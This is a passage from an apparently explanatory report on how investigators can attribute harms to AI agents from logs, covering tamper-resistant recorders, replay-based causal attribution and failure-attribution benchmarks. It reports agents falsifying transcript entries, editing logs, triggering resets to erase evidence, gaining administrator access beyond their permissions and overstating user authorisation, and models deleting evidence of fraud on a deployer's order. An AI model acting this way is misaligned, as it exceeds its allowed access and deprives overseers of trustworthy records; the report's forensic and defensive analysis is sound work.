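With unsigned logs, the investigator in each of these cases would have to decide whether A, the shop or a recording fault was responsible. But signatures don't solve the problem of stolen credentials. If B had stolen A's signing key, condition 4 would no longer hold and the evidence would expose A for what B did.

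*Secure Network Provenance* (Zhou, Fei and colleagues, 2011) extends the idea from finding faults to explaining events. Its system, SNooPy, builds a graph that connects each event to its causes. An investigator starts with the symptom, such as a missing catalogue, and works backwards. Events are black if legitimate, red if a machine misbehaved, and yellow if the machine responsible hasn't yet returned an explanation.

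The design assumes that an attacker may control any number of the machines and that the investigator trusts only her own. Its graph has these properties:

- **Accurate:** Any event shown on a correct machine really happened, is black, and has its true causes and effects.
- **Complete:** Given enough evidence from the correct machines, the graph contains every event on them, and at least one red or yellow event for each machine whose fault affected a correct one.
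- **Monotonic:** New evidence adds to the graph without removing anything from it.

The investigator can therefore trace any symptom she observes to at least one faulty machine. She may not find them all, because she may be unable to trace past a yellow event. Faulty machines can also lie about their own inputs or exchange secret messages. If a machine gives two incompatible explanations, she knows that it is faulty but not which explanation, if either, is true. The system accepts one of them.

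SNooPy depends on seven conditions. Messages between correct machines must eventually arrive, each machine must have a certified key, and the hashes and signatures must be secure. Messages must normally arrive within a set time, and clocks must agree to within a set limit. The software must be deterministic, except where its designers have declared that an output may or may not follow from certain inputs. The investigator must have permission to see the whole graph.

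SNooPy could be easier to adapt to agents than PeerReview because of its exception for optional outputs, which would cover a model's choice of tool call. Permission to see everything is reasonable within one company, but it would be much harder to get between A and B, which are unlikely to show each other their customers' activity. Zhou and colleagues offer a way to hide confidential steps, but it makes the explanation less detailed.

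### When an AI system reads the logs

METR had AI analysts do most of its reading. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such analysts can distinguish what a log proves from what it only suggests, using 64 saved actions by agents in a simulated bank. The researchers had asked the agents to name the inputs behind each action, using identifiers such as "in-3". In one case, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and cited in-3.

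Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the logs. They had to determine whether a value such as the account number appeared in the user's request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited. A reader may need a table linking identifiers to records to tell which ones the agent cited. The identifier in-3 probably refers to the bill, but nobody can verify that without the table.

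The researchers supplied this table in some tests and withheld it in others. Of the 64 cases, 28 could not be answered without it, so a reader who lacked the table should have declined to answer those.

| Reader | Table supplied | Correctly declined | Correct and supported | Unsupported | Unsupported, but matching the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
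| Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet still found every record containing the value in all 64 cases, so careless reading doesn't explain its 26 unsupported answers. It guessed which of those records the agent had cited, and usually guessed right. A test that compared its answers only with the full record would have marked 22 of the 26 as correct.

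With the table, the evidence justified 49 of Sonnet's 64 answers, up from 26, and 49 of Luna's 64, up from 38. These counts include correct refusals. Agreement with the full record rose less, from 46 to 49 for Sonnet and from 43 to 49 for Luna, so the table's main benefit was turning lucky guesses into findings somebody could check. Replacing the identifiers with random strings, which might have discouraged guessing, reduced Luna's unsupported answers from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26.

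Asking a second AI system is a poor safeguard against unsupported answers. Without the table, both readers gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases. Their agreement adds little evidence, just as the hosting company's copy of the shop's log adds little to the original.

A simple program did better than either model. It searched for the exact text, looked up the identifiers in the table if there was one, and otherwise declined to answer. It was right in all 64 cases, with or without the table. The task suited the program because every question had a mechanical answer.

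Because the researchers removed the tables, the study doesn't show how often real logs lack them. Both models also ran with their reasoning turned off, and they might do better with it on. Still, an AI analyst that links run 27 to the shop's 14:02:10 entry should have to name the entries that connect them. A program can then check that those entries exist and contain the same token or text.

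## Which forensic assumptions fail when an agent can alter logs

An AI analyst that cites every log entry correctly will still be wrong if the agent under investigation falsified the entries. The worm studies didn't have to address this problem. They relied on five mostly unstated assumptions: the suspect doesn't write the logs, it leaves traces it can't foresee, tampering leaves marks, separate logs provide independent evidence, and an address or account stays with one actor. Skilled human intruders could already violate each of these assumptions. Agents can do so more routinely, and many of them can share what they learn.

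### The suspect doesn't write the record

Sasser ran with enough privileges to change the logs on any machine it infected, but it didn't change them because its author hadn't written any code to do so. Human intruders are less predictable. Casey's forged log entry didn't even require an administrator's password. Log tampering has been a known problem since at least 1998, the date of a design that Sardianos and colleagues cite for protecting logs on untrusted machines.

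Unlike an intruder, an agent doesn't have to break into the machine that stores its log, because it already works there. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares how operating systems and agents protect their logs. An operating system can restrict who writes to its log folders and can make a file append-only, so programs can add entries but not change old ones. Most agents keep a simple log file without these protections, and a malicious tool or skill (an add-on that gives the agent a new ability) can overwrite it.

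The deployer may also want evidence deleted. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent monitors staff messages at a fictional bank. An employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to meet the chief executive, and then writes that they are bleeding in the basement. The chief executive tells the agent to delete the employee's messages. Rivasseau ran the simulation ten times on each of 16 models, and the agents deleted messages in 105 of the 160 runs. Seven models did so in every run, and four never did.

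The instructions pushed the agents towards this result by telling them to obey the chief executive, protect profits and delete messages that could make the company liable. The runs also date from January 2026, so newer models may behave differently. But most of the models tested would have destroyed evidence if a deployer had asked them to.

In 85 of the runs, the agent acknowledged in writing that it was suppressing evidence of fraud or violence. If the bank used a hosted model, the messages would have been sent to the provider before the agent deleted them, so the provider's log could contain the messages, the order to delete them and the agent's reasons.

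In the ExploitGym runs of July 2026, agents edited logs they could reach inside their containers. According to METR, the edits didn't affect the investigators' transcripts, which came from a separate recorder. Investigators can still assume that logs are unaltered if the agent hasn't reached the recorder, but they have to check that it hasn't.

The agents' message board was less secure. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the system that held it, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until the next day. METR found attempts to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded. It thinks significant changes are unlikely, though it had no transcripts from the 19th to check.

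### The suspect leaves traces it can't foresee

Unlike a worm, a human intruder can adapt to the logs on a particular machine by finding out what the machine records and sticking to actions that look ordinary. Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which attackers replaced rare actions with common ones to evade detectors that analyse system activity.

An agent can look for logs on every machine it enters. At least 20% of the agents in METR's transcripts expressed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts, or about half by a looser count. They wrongly expected a grader to check how they had obtained each answer, and they wanted to satisfy it.

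The agents had therefore prepared for a nonexistent reader and mostly ignored the people who later read their work. METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to avoid detection by humans, though it could have missed stronger ones.

The agents guessed correctly that the logs within their reach were "not source of truth", but knowing that a better record probably existed didn't help them change it. They also encrypted much of their attack code and split it into pieces. Hugging Face still deciphered most of it from logs the agents had left on the Modal customer's sandbox, according to the summary Schneier quotes.

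An investigator should therefore give extra weight to records the agent probably didn't know about. Ruling out such knowledge is harder for an agent than for a worm, because the agent may have read the documentation for every product involved.

### Tampering leaves marks

This assumption was never safe against a careful forger, who could have avoided the wrong date that gave away Casey's false entry.

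Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a 2026 report on the model's testing, describes earlier versions of the model hiding what they had done after breaking rules, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. In one case summarised by the blogger kenhuangus, the model edited files without permission, then altered git, which records a software project's history, so the edits wouldn't show up in it. An investigator who relied on that history would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

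An agent may also falsify a record without trying to hide anything. In an example from OpenAI, a training task told an agent to publish a post on a test website and set its "updated" time to a particular date. The website had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator access and changed it. The training system rewarded the agent for this. An investigator who trusted the false time would be wrong about when the post was updated, even though the agent hadn't meant to deceive anyone.

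Anthropic's 0.001% is a share of all interactions, most of them uneventful. Tampering may be far more common in the sessions investigators usually start with, in which something has gone wrong. METR found falsified tool-call entries in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and tried to make a stolen answer look legitimate.

A falsified transcript entry contains a command that the machine never ran, or a result that the command didn't produce. In one entry, the command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript has "SPOOFTEST". All the falsified entries that METR found were small tests like this one, and easy to spot.

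Even a less obvious falsification could have left evidence. The agents had to prepare it with ordinary tool calls, which the transcript also contains. A false result must also be consistent with the events around it. The command that should have printed "REAL" included a pause, but the result came back immediately because the command never ran. An investigator could have noticed the missing pause if the transcripts had recorded the exact time of each action, but they didn't.

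Missing entries are not reliable evidence of tampering, because ordinary faults also cause them. METR estimates that container resets erased the record of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the message board. Some agents tried to trigger a reset to remove evidence that they had seen an answer. METR is fairly confident that none had succeeded by 13 July, because the board shows a long history of failed attempts. But a deliberate reset would have erased recent transcript entries just as an accidental one does.

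OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors "ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that agents altered results in the transcripts. The graders and monitors may use a different record, or OpenAI may mean only that no agent changed an entry after the recorder had stored it. METR also found no successful changes of that kind, though it couldn't rule them out.

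A recorder that the agent can't reach protects an entry from being altered after it arrives, but it will also store entries that were false when they arrived.

### What an unsuccessful search proves

METR also looked for subtle falsifications and for agents that had falsified many entries to achieve something, and found neither. How strongly this suggests that there were none depends on how likely METR was to find them if they existed.

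Let *d* be the chance that a search detects subtle tampering if it exists. Subtle tampering is designed to make *d* small. If the search never raises a false alarm, finding nothing multiplies the odds of tampering by 1 − *d*. Suppose an investigator starts with a 10% probability of tampering. If *d* is 90%, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 1%, but if *d* is 5%, the probability falls only to about 9.5%.

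METR's searches missed even some of the obvious cases. An early search for deception didn't pick up the falsified tool calls. A later search, designed to find transcript tampering, missed some of the tampering by PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main message board, so the 7% figure is probably too low.

METR reasonably replies that the small tests it found are far less severe than tampering that erases all evidence of itself. If agents had attempted such tampering, METR would expect to see some cases of intermediate severity.

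The strength of this argument depends on how many intermediate attempts there would have been. If the search had a 30% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of missing all *n* would be 0.7ⁿ.

| Intermediate attempts | Chance of missing all of them |
|---|---|
| 2 | 49% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 20 | 0.1% |

The reply is convincing if many agents needed practice, but much weaker if one agent solved the problem and gave the others a finished tool. Agents did share finished tools on the message board, and others soon reproduced the results. But METR also saw the techniques improve in stages, and some agents seem to have crashed their own runs while experimenting. METR didn't notice any messages announcing a more ambitious success, though it didn't search for them thoroughly.

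Given the reply, extensive hidden tampering was unlikely up to 13 July. The reply is weaker evidence against tampering in the following week, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems and might have become able to alter older transcripts. METR didn't have the later transcripts that could have shown them trying.

### Separate logs are independent witnesses

A human intruder who controls several machines can change the logs on all of them. An agent can also make two companies' logs agree on something false without editing either one.

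Suppose run 27's transcript has a command to check the bookshop's stock, but the agent has tampered with its own tools so that the machine sends the deletion instead. The log kept by P, the provider, would match B's transcript. Both would contain the stock check, because that is the command the model wrote, and the same false result, because B's software sent that result back to the model. The shop's log would have the deletion, and so might the log of a firewall outside B's machine.

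The provider's log is a good check on whether somebody later edited the deployer's transcript, but it doesn't reliably show whether the commands ran as written.

The Hugging Face investigation also relied partly on records that the agents could have altered. Its count of about 17,600 actions came from logs on the sandbox, which the agents controlled. Any action that also appears in the logs of Hugging Face's own servers is supported by a separate source, but the others are supported only by the sandbox logs. The company's summary doesn't include the number of actions in each group. Nothing suggests that the agents falsified the sandbox logs, but the total is less certain than it looks.

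Sardianos and colleagues designed HANSARD to withstand three adversaries:

| Adversary | What it does | What comparing organisations' logs can expose |
|---|---|---|
| An outside attacker | Plants instructions in content that an agent reads, without touching the logs | Where the instruction came from, if the source kept a record |
| An agent that expects an investigation | Gives misleading reasons, works through harmless-looking intermediaries and uses hidden channels | False entries about actions that reached another organisation, but not false reasons or unrecorded messages |
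| A colluding recorder | Omits, reorders or invents entries in the logs it controls | Contradictions with another organisation's log |

The first two entries in the last column are inferences from how the logs work. The third comes from Sardianos and colleagues, who argue that nobody can defeat a colluding recorder within one trust domain (a group of systems under one party's control), and that investigators can expose it only as an inconsistency between domains.

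Comparing logs can reveal alterations only if another organisation recorded the same event and isn't colluding. In July 2026, OpenAI was both deployer and provider, so comparing its agents' transcripts with its own records of model calls wouldn't have met this condition, but comparing them with Hugging Face's server logs would have.

An agent that expects an investigation is probably the hardest to expose. If run 27 deleted the catalogue and wrote that it was removing duplicates, the logs of B, P and the shop could all be accurate, and none would contradict the reason it gave.

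### An address or account stays with one actor

The account or computer recorded in a log doesn't reliably identify who acted, because human intruders have long used stolen passwords and chains of hijacked computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did much the same, but they also left credentials where hundreds of other agents could use them.

Even before the attack, many agents could appear in logs under one account, because OpenAI had given its research agents a shared credential for Artifactory. Agents also created administrator accounts for themselves, 22 of which OpenAI later removed. An agent used a secret key from Hugging Face to forge a token and download a private file from a user's account. Investigators reading a log of that download might have attributed it to an uninvolved user. Agents also used stolen credentials to connect the sandbox to Hugging Face's private network,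 so some of the traffic could have appeared to come from inside the company.

A credential can also pass from one model to another. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a key and some code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to give themselves administrator access. An investigator who attributed every use of that key to one actor would have combined the actions of two models as well as many instances.

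One agent can also have several accounts. In AISI's tests, an agent invented people to support its code change, so someone counting accounts would have overestimated the support for it.

The agents also had trouble identifying each other. On 13 July, one admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action. Agents began signing messages after that, but only the first post tied a key to a particular agent. METR also found an agent that seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

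Using a credential still shows that the user had access to a secret by a certain time, which can narrow the list of suspects. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent first read secret settings from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, and credentials from Hugging Face's servers appeared on the message board at 05:04. If one of those credentials was used at 04:50, the user was probably one of the few agents that had already obtained it, but by 06:00 it could have been any agent that had read the board.

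### The agent's own explanation

Sardianos and colleagues reject an agent's own explanation as proof of a cause because research shows that the reasons a model gives don't reliably match what determined its behaviour. They treat the explanation as an artifact that itself needs explaining.

The reasoning in METR's transcripts was still very informative. Agents wrote openly about faking logs and deleting messages, and METR's search found no attempts to disguise the reasoning itself. METR isn't sure why. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged at all. OpenAI also tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so the agents may not have learned to worry about who reads it.

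The agents were less honest in what they wrote for outsiders. One submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and described it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". An investigator should therefore consider who the agent expected to read an explanation, and give more weight to reasoning it thought was private than to a message to a victim.

Models' reasoning may become less useful to investigators. OpenAI is extending its monitoring of that reasoning across training and evaluation. Sardianos and colleagues warn that reasoning becomes less informative when training rewards a model for satisfying a monitor. Monitoring without such rewards doesn't necessarily have this effect, so an investigator would need to know how the developer trained the model.

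A model's visible output can also conflict with its reasoning. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes tests that gave models a partly completed session containing small actions that compromised research. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview continued the attempt in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, it was also much more likely to produce output that misrepresented its reasoning. Many investigators will have only the output, so they could miss the mismatch.

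Claims about permission need particular care. In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safeguards by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases and those in which the model started subagents without permission checks together accounted for fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. If run 27 wrote that the customer had approved the deletion, B should look for the customer's message.

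An agent's account can also be wrong without any intent to deceive, as with the agent that had no memory of its own messages after a reset. Questioning an agent after the event can produce the same kind of error. If B reopened run 27's session and asked why the agent deleted the catalogue, the model would answer from the stored transcript, including any false entries. A new instance of the same model would have no more information about the deletion than any other reader of the transcript.

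Researchers may eventually be able to check an explanation against the model's internal activity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic's tools for examining this activity found features related to concealment in the model. Such a feature might show that a model was concealing something, but it wouldn't identify a false log entry. The check also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

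For now, an agent's explanation is most useful when it contains claims an investigator can check. If the agent writes that it deleted a file, the investigator can look for an earlier copy and for the command that removed it. The investigator may have no way to check a claim that the agent meant no harm.

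## When many agents contributed to one action

Suppose B recovers complete, unaltered logs for all forty of its instances and finds that four instances played a part in the deletion. Run 12 found the password to the shop's server in a public file. Run 19 wrote a script that used the password to delete the catalogue. Run 27 ran the script. Run 31 also had a copy of the script and was about to run it when it saw that the catalogue was already gone.

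All the logs show that run 27 sent the request. But under the usual "but-for" test, something caused a harm only if the harm wouldn't have happened without it. Run 27 fails that test because run 31 would have deleted the catalogue a minute later. Runs 12 and 19 pass it, although neither touched the catalogue. Cases like this were probably common in the Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents.

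### Working backwards through a graph

Sardianos and colleagues date the reconstruction of causes from logs to BackTracker, a 2003 tool for Linux. An administrator gives the tool a sign of an intrusion, such as an altered file, and it draws a graph of everything that could have led to it. An arrow means that one thing could have affected another, as a process affects the files it writes and a file affects the processes that read it.

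BackTracker reads the log from the latest event to the earliest. It adds an event only if that event affected something already in the graph, and did so early enough to matter. The same procedure would work on B's logs, reading this table from the bottom up:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 12 saves the password in a shared note | Added |
| 2 | Run 8 reads the note | Ignored, because run 8 affected nothing in the graph |
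| 3 | Run 19 reads the note | Added |
| 4 | Run 19 saves the script in a shared folder | Added |
| 5 | Run 27 reads the script | Added |
| 6 | Run 31 reads the script | Ignored, because run 31 affected nothing in the graph |
| 7 | Run 27 deletes the catalogue | Starting point |
| 8 | Run 12 edits the note | Ignored, because it came too late |

The graph leads back to run 12, much as the Sasser logs led from one infected machine to the one before it. It omits run 31, as a record of what happened should. But B can't tell from the graph that run 27 made no difference.

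In one real intrusion, BackTracker logged about 1.2 million events. The graph kept 9,825 of them, and filters cut those to 28. Much of what the filters removed came from a few files that nearly everything reads. Each command shell reads a history file when it starts and commonly writes to it when it exits, so the file connected the intruder's activity to a researcher's logins. The tool also ignores weak influences, such as a new filename appearing in a folder, because an attacker can rarely control much that way.

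An agent's context, all the text its model reads before each step, causes the same problem as the history file on a much larger scale. Any earlier entry could have affected any later one, so a transcript with *n* entries has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, or 499,500 for 1,000 entries. Knowing the order of events doesn't rule out any of these links. If several agents write to a shared context, the links also run between agents. Sardianos and colleagues conclude that every token in such a context is a potential cause of every later action.

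One proposal is to group the text by source, so that a web page or a message counts as one item. Software would then discard items that have little in common with the action in wording or meaning, and rank the rest by the model's internal attention if the investigator can see it. These steps only help the investigator choose what to test. To show that an item affected the action, the investigator has to remove it and run the agents again.

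The first filter could discard an important message, such as a supervising agent's "yes, go ahead", because it has no words in common with the deletion command.

### Removing an agent and replaying the rest

HANSARD, the design by Sardianos and colleagues, measures an agent's effect by suppressing it in a replay. The notation is:

- *φ* is the harm, here the loss of the catalogue.
- *T* is the recorded run, and *P*_T(*φ*) is the probability of the harm when the investigator replays that run.
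- *X* is the agent or event that the investigator removes.
- do(*X* ← ⊥) means suppressing *X*, so that the other agents receive nothing from it.

The effect of removing *X* is

*v*(*X*) = *P*_T(*φ*) − *P*_T(*φ* | do(*X* ← ⊥))

The other agents are free to react during each replay. If the catalogue disappears in 98 of 100 ordinary replays and in 96 of 100 replays without run 27, then *v*(run 27) is 0.02. If it disappears in only 10 of 100 replays without run 12, then *v*(run 12) is 0.88.

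A second measure stops the other agents from compensating. The investigator picks a set of events *W* and holds them as they were in the recorded run:

*v*_W(*X*) = *P*_W(*φ*) − *P*_W(*φ* | do(*X* ← ⊥))

Here *P*_W is the probability of the harm in replays with those events fixed. Run 31 deleted nothing in the recorded run, so the investigator keeps it from deleting anything in the replays. Removing run 27 now prevents the loss of the catalogue, and *v*_W(run 27) is close to 1. HANSARD therefore counts run 27 as a cause, and reports that showing this required fixing the behaviour of one other agent.

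The investigator may hold events fixed only as they actually happened, a rule from Joseph Halpern's 2015 definition of causation. The lower end of the effect's 95% confidence interval must also exceed a threshold that the investigator states with the finding. Nobody can try every possible set of fixed events, *W*, so a failed search means only that there was no cause within the limits of the search.

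### Measuring what the group did together

A deployer who wanted to avoid blame could give the same harmful job to several interchangeable agents, so that removing any one of them changes nothing. Sardianos and colleagues call this "attribution laundering". To detect it, they compare the effect of removing all the agents together with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone:

*ρ* = (*v*(all) − Σ *v*(each)) / *v*(all)

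The formula applies only if *v*(all) is above zero. Suppose that replays are perfect, so every effect is 0 or 1.

If two agents are interchangeable, removing only one has an effect of 0 because the other still does the damage. Removing both prevents the damage, so *v*(all) = 1 and *ρ* = (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value.

Now suppose one agent must find the password before another can use it. Removing either one prevents the harm, so each has an effect of 1. Removing both also has an effect of 1, because there was only one harm to prevent. This gives *ρ* = (1 − 2)/1 = −1. *ρ* falls further with more agents in the sequence.

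Combining the two arrangements gives less helpful results:

| Arrangement | *v* of each agent | *v*(all) | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two interchangeable agents | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two agents, both needed in sequence | 1, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| One needed agent, then two interchangeable ones | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The bookshop (runs 12, 19, 27 and 31) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −1 |

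The fourth arrangement has the same score as an agent working alone, so a deployer could hide a pair of interchangeable agents by adding an indispensable third. An investigator should therefore report the separate effects along with *ρ*. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how *ρ* behaves in mixed cases. Their paper proposes an architecture and reports no experiment, so nobody knows what value should arouse suspicion either. A high score can result from laundering, but also from spare agents that a company runs for reliability.

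HANSARD divides responsibility among the agents using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The investigator removes the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each agent with the average difference its removal makes. Two agents get half each whether either one would have been enough or both were needed.

In the bookshop case, the four runs can be removed in 24 orders. Removing run 12 is the step that saves the catalogue in ten of them, and removing run 19 is in another ten, so each gets a 5/12 share of responsibility. Runs 27 and 31 get 1/12 each. The agent that deleted the catalogue therefore has the same share as one that only stood by, and much less than the agent that found a password. Most people would probably reject that result. Sardianos and colleagues cite a study in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched human judgments, and their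 design leaves the verdict to people.

### Whether to trust a replay

All these measures assume that a replay resembles the original run, but the model may answer differently each time. Shah (2026) explains one reason in *Causal Agent Replay*: the rounding in a hosted model's arithmetic can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A single replay in which the catalogue survives therefore proves very little.

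Shah's program keeps everything before a chosen step as recorded, has the same model make that decision again, and lets the agent continue from there. It repeats this many times and reports a range for how often the harm occurs. If the harm occurs in 2 of 10 runs, the 95% interval for its true rate is about 6% to 51%. With 20 of 100, the interval narrows to about 13% to 29%.

Rerunning an early decision also changes every decision after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah instead looks for the "point of commitment", the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero. In one example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and sends a polite confirmation. The point of commitment is the decision, because the agent has already made up its mind by the time it calls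 the refund tool. With too few reruns, though, a late step's effect may be too uncertain to count, and the rule will pick a step that is too early.

*CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model suggest several corrections to a step, and counts the step as responsible if any of them makes the run succeed. More attempts can make this test less reliable. If each correction had a 10% chance of making the run succeed for unrelated reasons, the test would wrongly count a harmless step as responsible 65% of the time after ten independent attempts.

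Shah tested the program only on two small artificial models with known causes. In one, the harm occurred only if two steps went wrong together. The program gave those steps Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step about zero, close to the correct answer. Replaying agents with real tools is harder, and Shah's demonstrations used simulated ones. B can't delete the shop's catalogue a hundred times, so HANSARD would supply recorded tool results instead. But if a replayed agent requests a page that no agent fetched the first time, the recording won't contain the result.

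Replays can also agree with each other but differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored five copies of each state and ran each copy forward with a fixed program in place of a model. The five copies agreed in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time.

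The saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers, so all five copies restarted from the same wrong place. Saving that position removed every difference. The final score was the same in every case, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed replay methods and found no report of how often any method's replays matched the original.

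B can make a basic check by replaying the run with nothing removed. If the agents delete the catalogue in only 1 of 50 such replays, no agent can have an effect above 0.02, however responsible it was, and B would need thousands of replays to compare them. The rate could easily be that low if the model rarely chooses to delete the catalogue. The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model since the original run. For closed models that change without notice, Sardianos and colleagues recommend making no causal claim.

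### Finding the responsible agent automatically

Replays take a lot of compute, so most researchers ask a language model to read the log and identify the agent responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the standard test of this method, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, three experts labelled the agent responsible for the failure and the step where it made the decisive error, defined as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

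That rule guarantees a single answer. In the bookshop case it would probably select run 12, because it saved the password, though B might reasonably be more worried about an agent that runs a destructive script. The experts also judged the effect of a correction without rerunning anything, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

The best scores in the original study were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, each from a different way of prompting OpenAI's GPT-4o. Later methods have done much better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DuoTrace, a filter that picks out unusual steps for the model to read. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks how each agent used the information it received. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) arranges the log around the points where one agent hands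 work to another.

| Method | Model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores in the original study | GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| DuoTrace, with an earlier method called CORRECT | Qwen3.5-plus | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| BLADE | Jev | 64.1% | 46.7% |
| CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |

Every row covers all 184 runs. The BLADE figures combine its separate scores for the two parts of the benchmark. The comparison is a little unfair to BLADE, because CoLFA's model was given the correct answer to each task and BLADE's wasn't.

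Newer models do nearly as well without special methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 which agent and which step caused each failure. It found the right agent in 67% of the shorter runs and 82% of the longer ones, and the right step in 51% of the shorter runs and 36% of the longer ones. Judging from the percentages, they tested only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the scores are rough.

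Long transcripts remain a serious problem. LongRCA, a newer benchmark, has 1,140 runs that average 156 steps. The best method Luo and colleagues tested on it found the exact step only 23.6% of the time and came within five steps 36% of the time. Many of the transcripts in METR's investigation were far longer than 156 steps.

High scores on another benchmark, Who&When Pro, may overstate how well a method finds natural errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. They therefore know what caused each failure, which is an advantage over relying on experts' opinions. But inserted errors seem to be much easier to find. On runs from the same multi-agent system, Magentic-One, BLADE found the right step in 81% of those with inserted errors and 31% of those that failed naturally.

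Guo and colleagues also tested how much a graph like BackTracker's helps. Telling the model which steps depended on which raised accuracy in three groups of runs and slightly lowered it in a fourth. Adding a check on how each agent had used its information raised accuracy by another 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in all four. In one run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake passed into the final answer. A graph would connect these steps but wouldn't show which one went wrong.

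Perhaps no method can score much higher, because experts don't agree on the right answers. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some experts disagreed about how the agents should have approached the task, such as whether to search the web before writing code.

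In and colleagues conclude that earlier scores were low because the benchmark accepted only one answer, and that models were already capable enough. That is only partly convincing, because scores for identifying the step responsible have more than tripled on the original single-answer benchmark. An expert may also be the only one to mark a step because they were stricter or less careful than the others, so disagreement among experts doesn't prove that a failure had several causes.

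The agents in these benchmarks were also trying to answer questions correctly, and each run had a single complete log. An investigator of the bookshop's loss would have incomplete logs from several companies, and perhaps agents with a reason to conceal what they did. Even in the easier setting, a model gets the exact step wrong about half the time, so its answer is better used to choose which agents to remove first in a replay than to name a culprit.

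## Keeping and sharing logs so that a later dispute can be settled

The bookshop's problem is hard mainly because nobody prepared for it. The shop logged a name that anyone could copy, B's agents shared one login, and each company kept its log on its own machine. Later analysis cannot recover entries that were never logged. Most of the remedies predate AI agents, and a deployer can adopt them one at a time.

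### A recorder the agent can't reach

The harness that carries out an agent's tool calls usually also writes the agent's log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to check the source code of 16 agent frameworks. They found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept an append-only log, but the harness wrote it. The other thirteen kept no such log.

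The researchers then built an alternative in which all of an agent's traffic with its model had to pass through a separate program that logged every request and reply. Another program logged the processes started and files changed on the machine. The harness couldn't write to either log and had no other route to the internet. The researchers then ran a simple comparison of the harness's record and the outside one to look for text that appeared in only one of them.

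In 84 runs using GPT-5.5, with the rules of comparison fixed in advance, this method found 64 of the 66 alterations that the researchers had made to the harnesses' records. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, but found real gaps in 15 of them. The coding agent SWE-agent had refused some of the model's replies and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. In another set of runs, three AI models that read only the harness's record noticed 49%, 49% and 85% of the alterations. The third also suspected 42% of the unaltered records.

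An outside recorder can still store false information. In a harder experiment, the harness changed a failed software test result to a pass before the model saw it, so both the harness's record and the traffic log contained the false result. The process log exposed the change all 11 times because it included the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. Exit codes wouldn't help in the bookshop case, because a successful deletion and a successful stock check normally return the same code.

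The recorder may also have flaws. According to METR's *Updates*, two researchers spent three weeks in 2026 attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. That October, METR argued that companies should treat such tools as security-critical.

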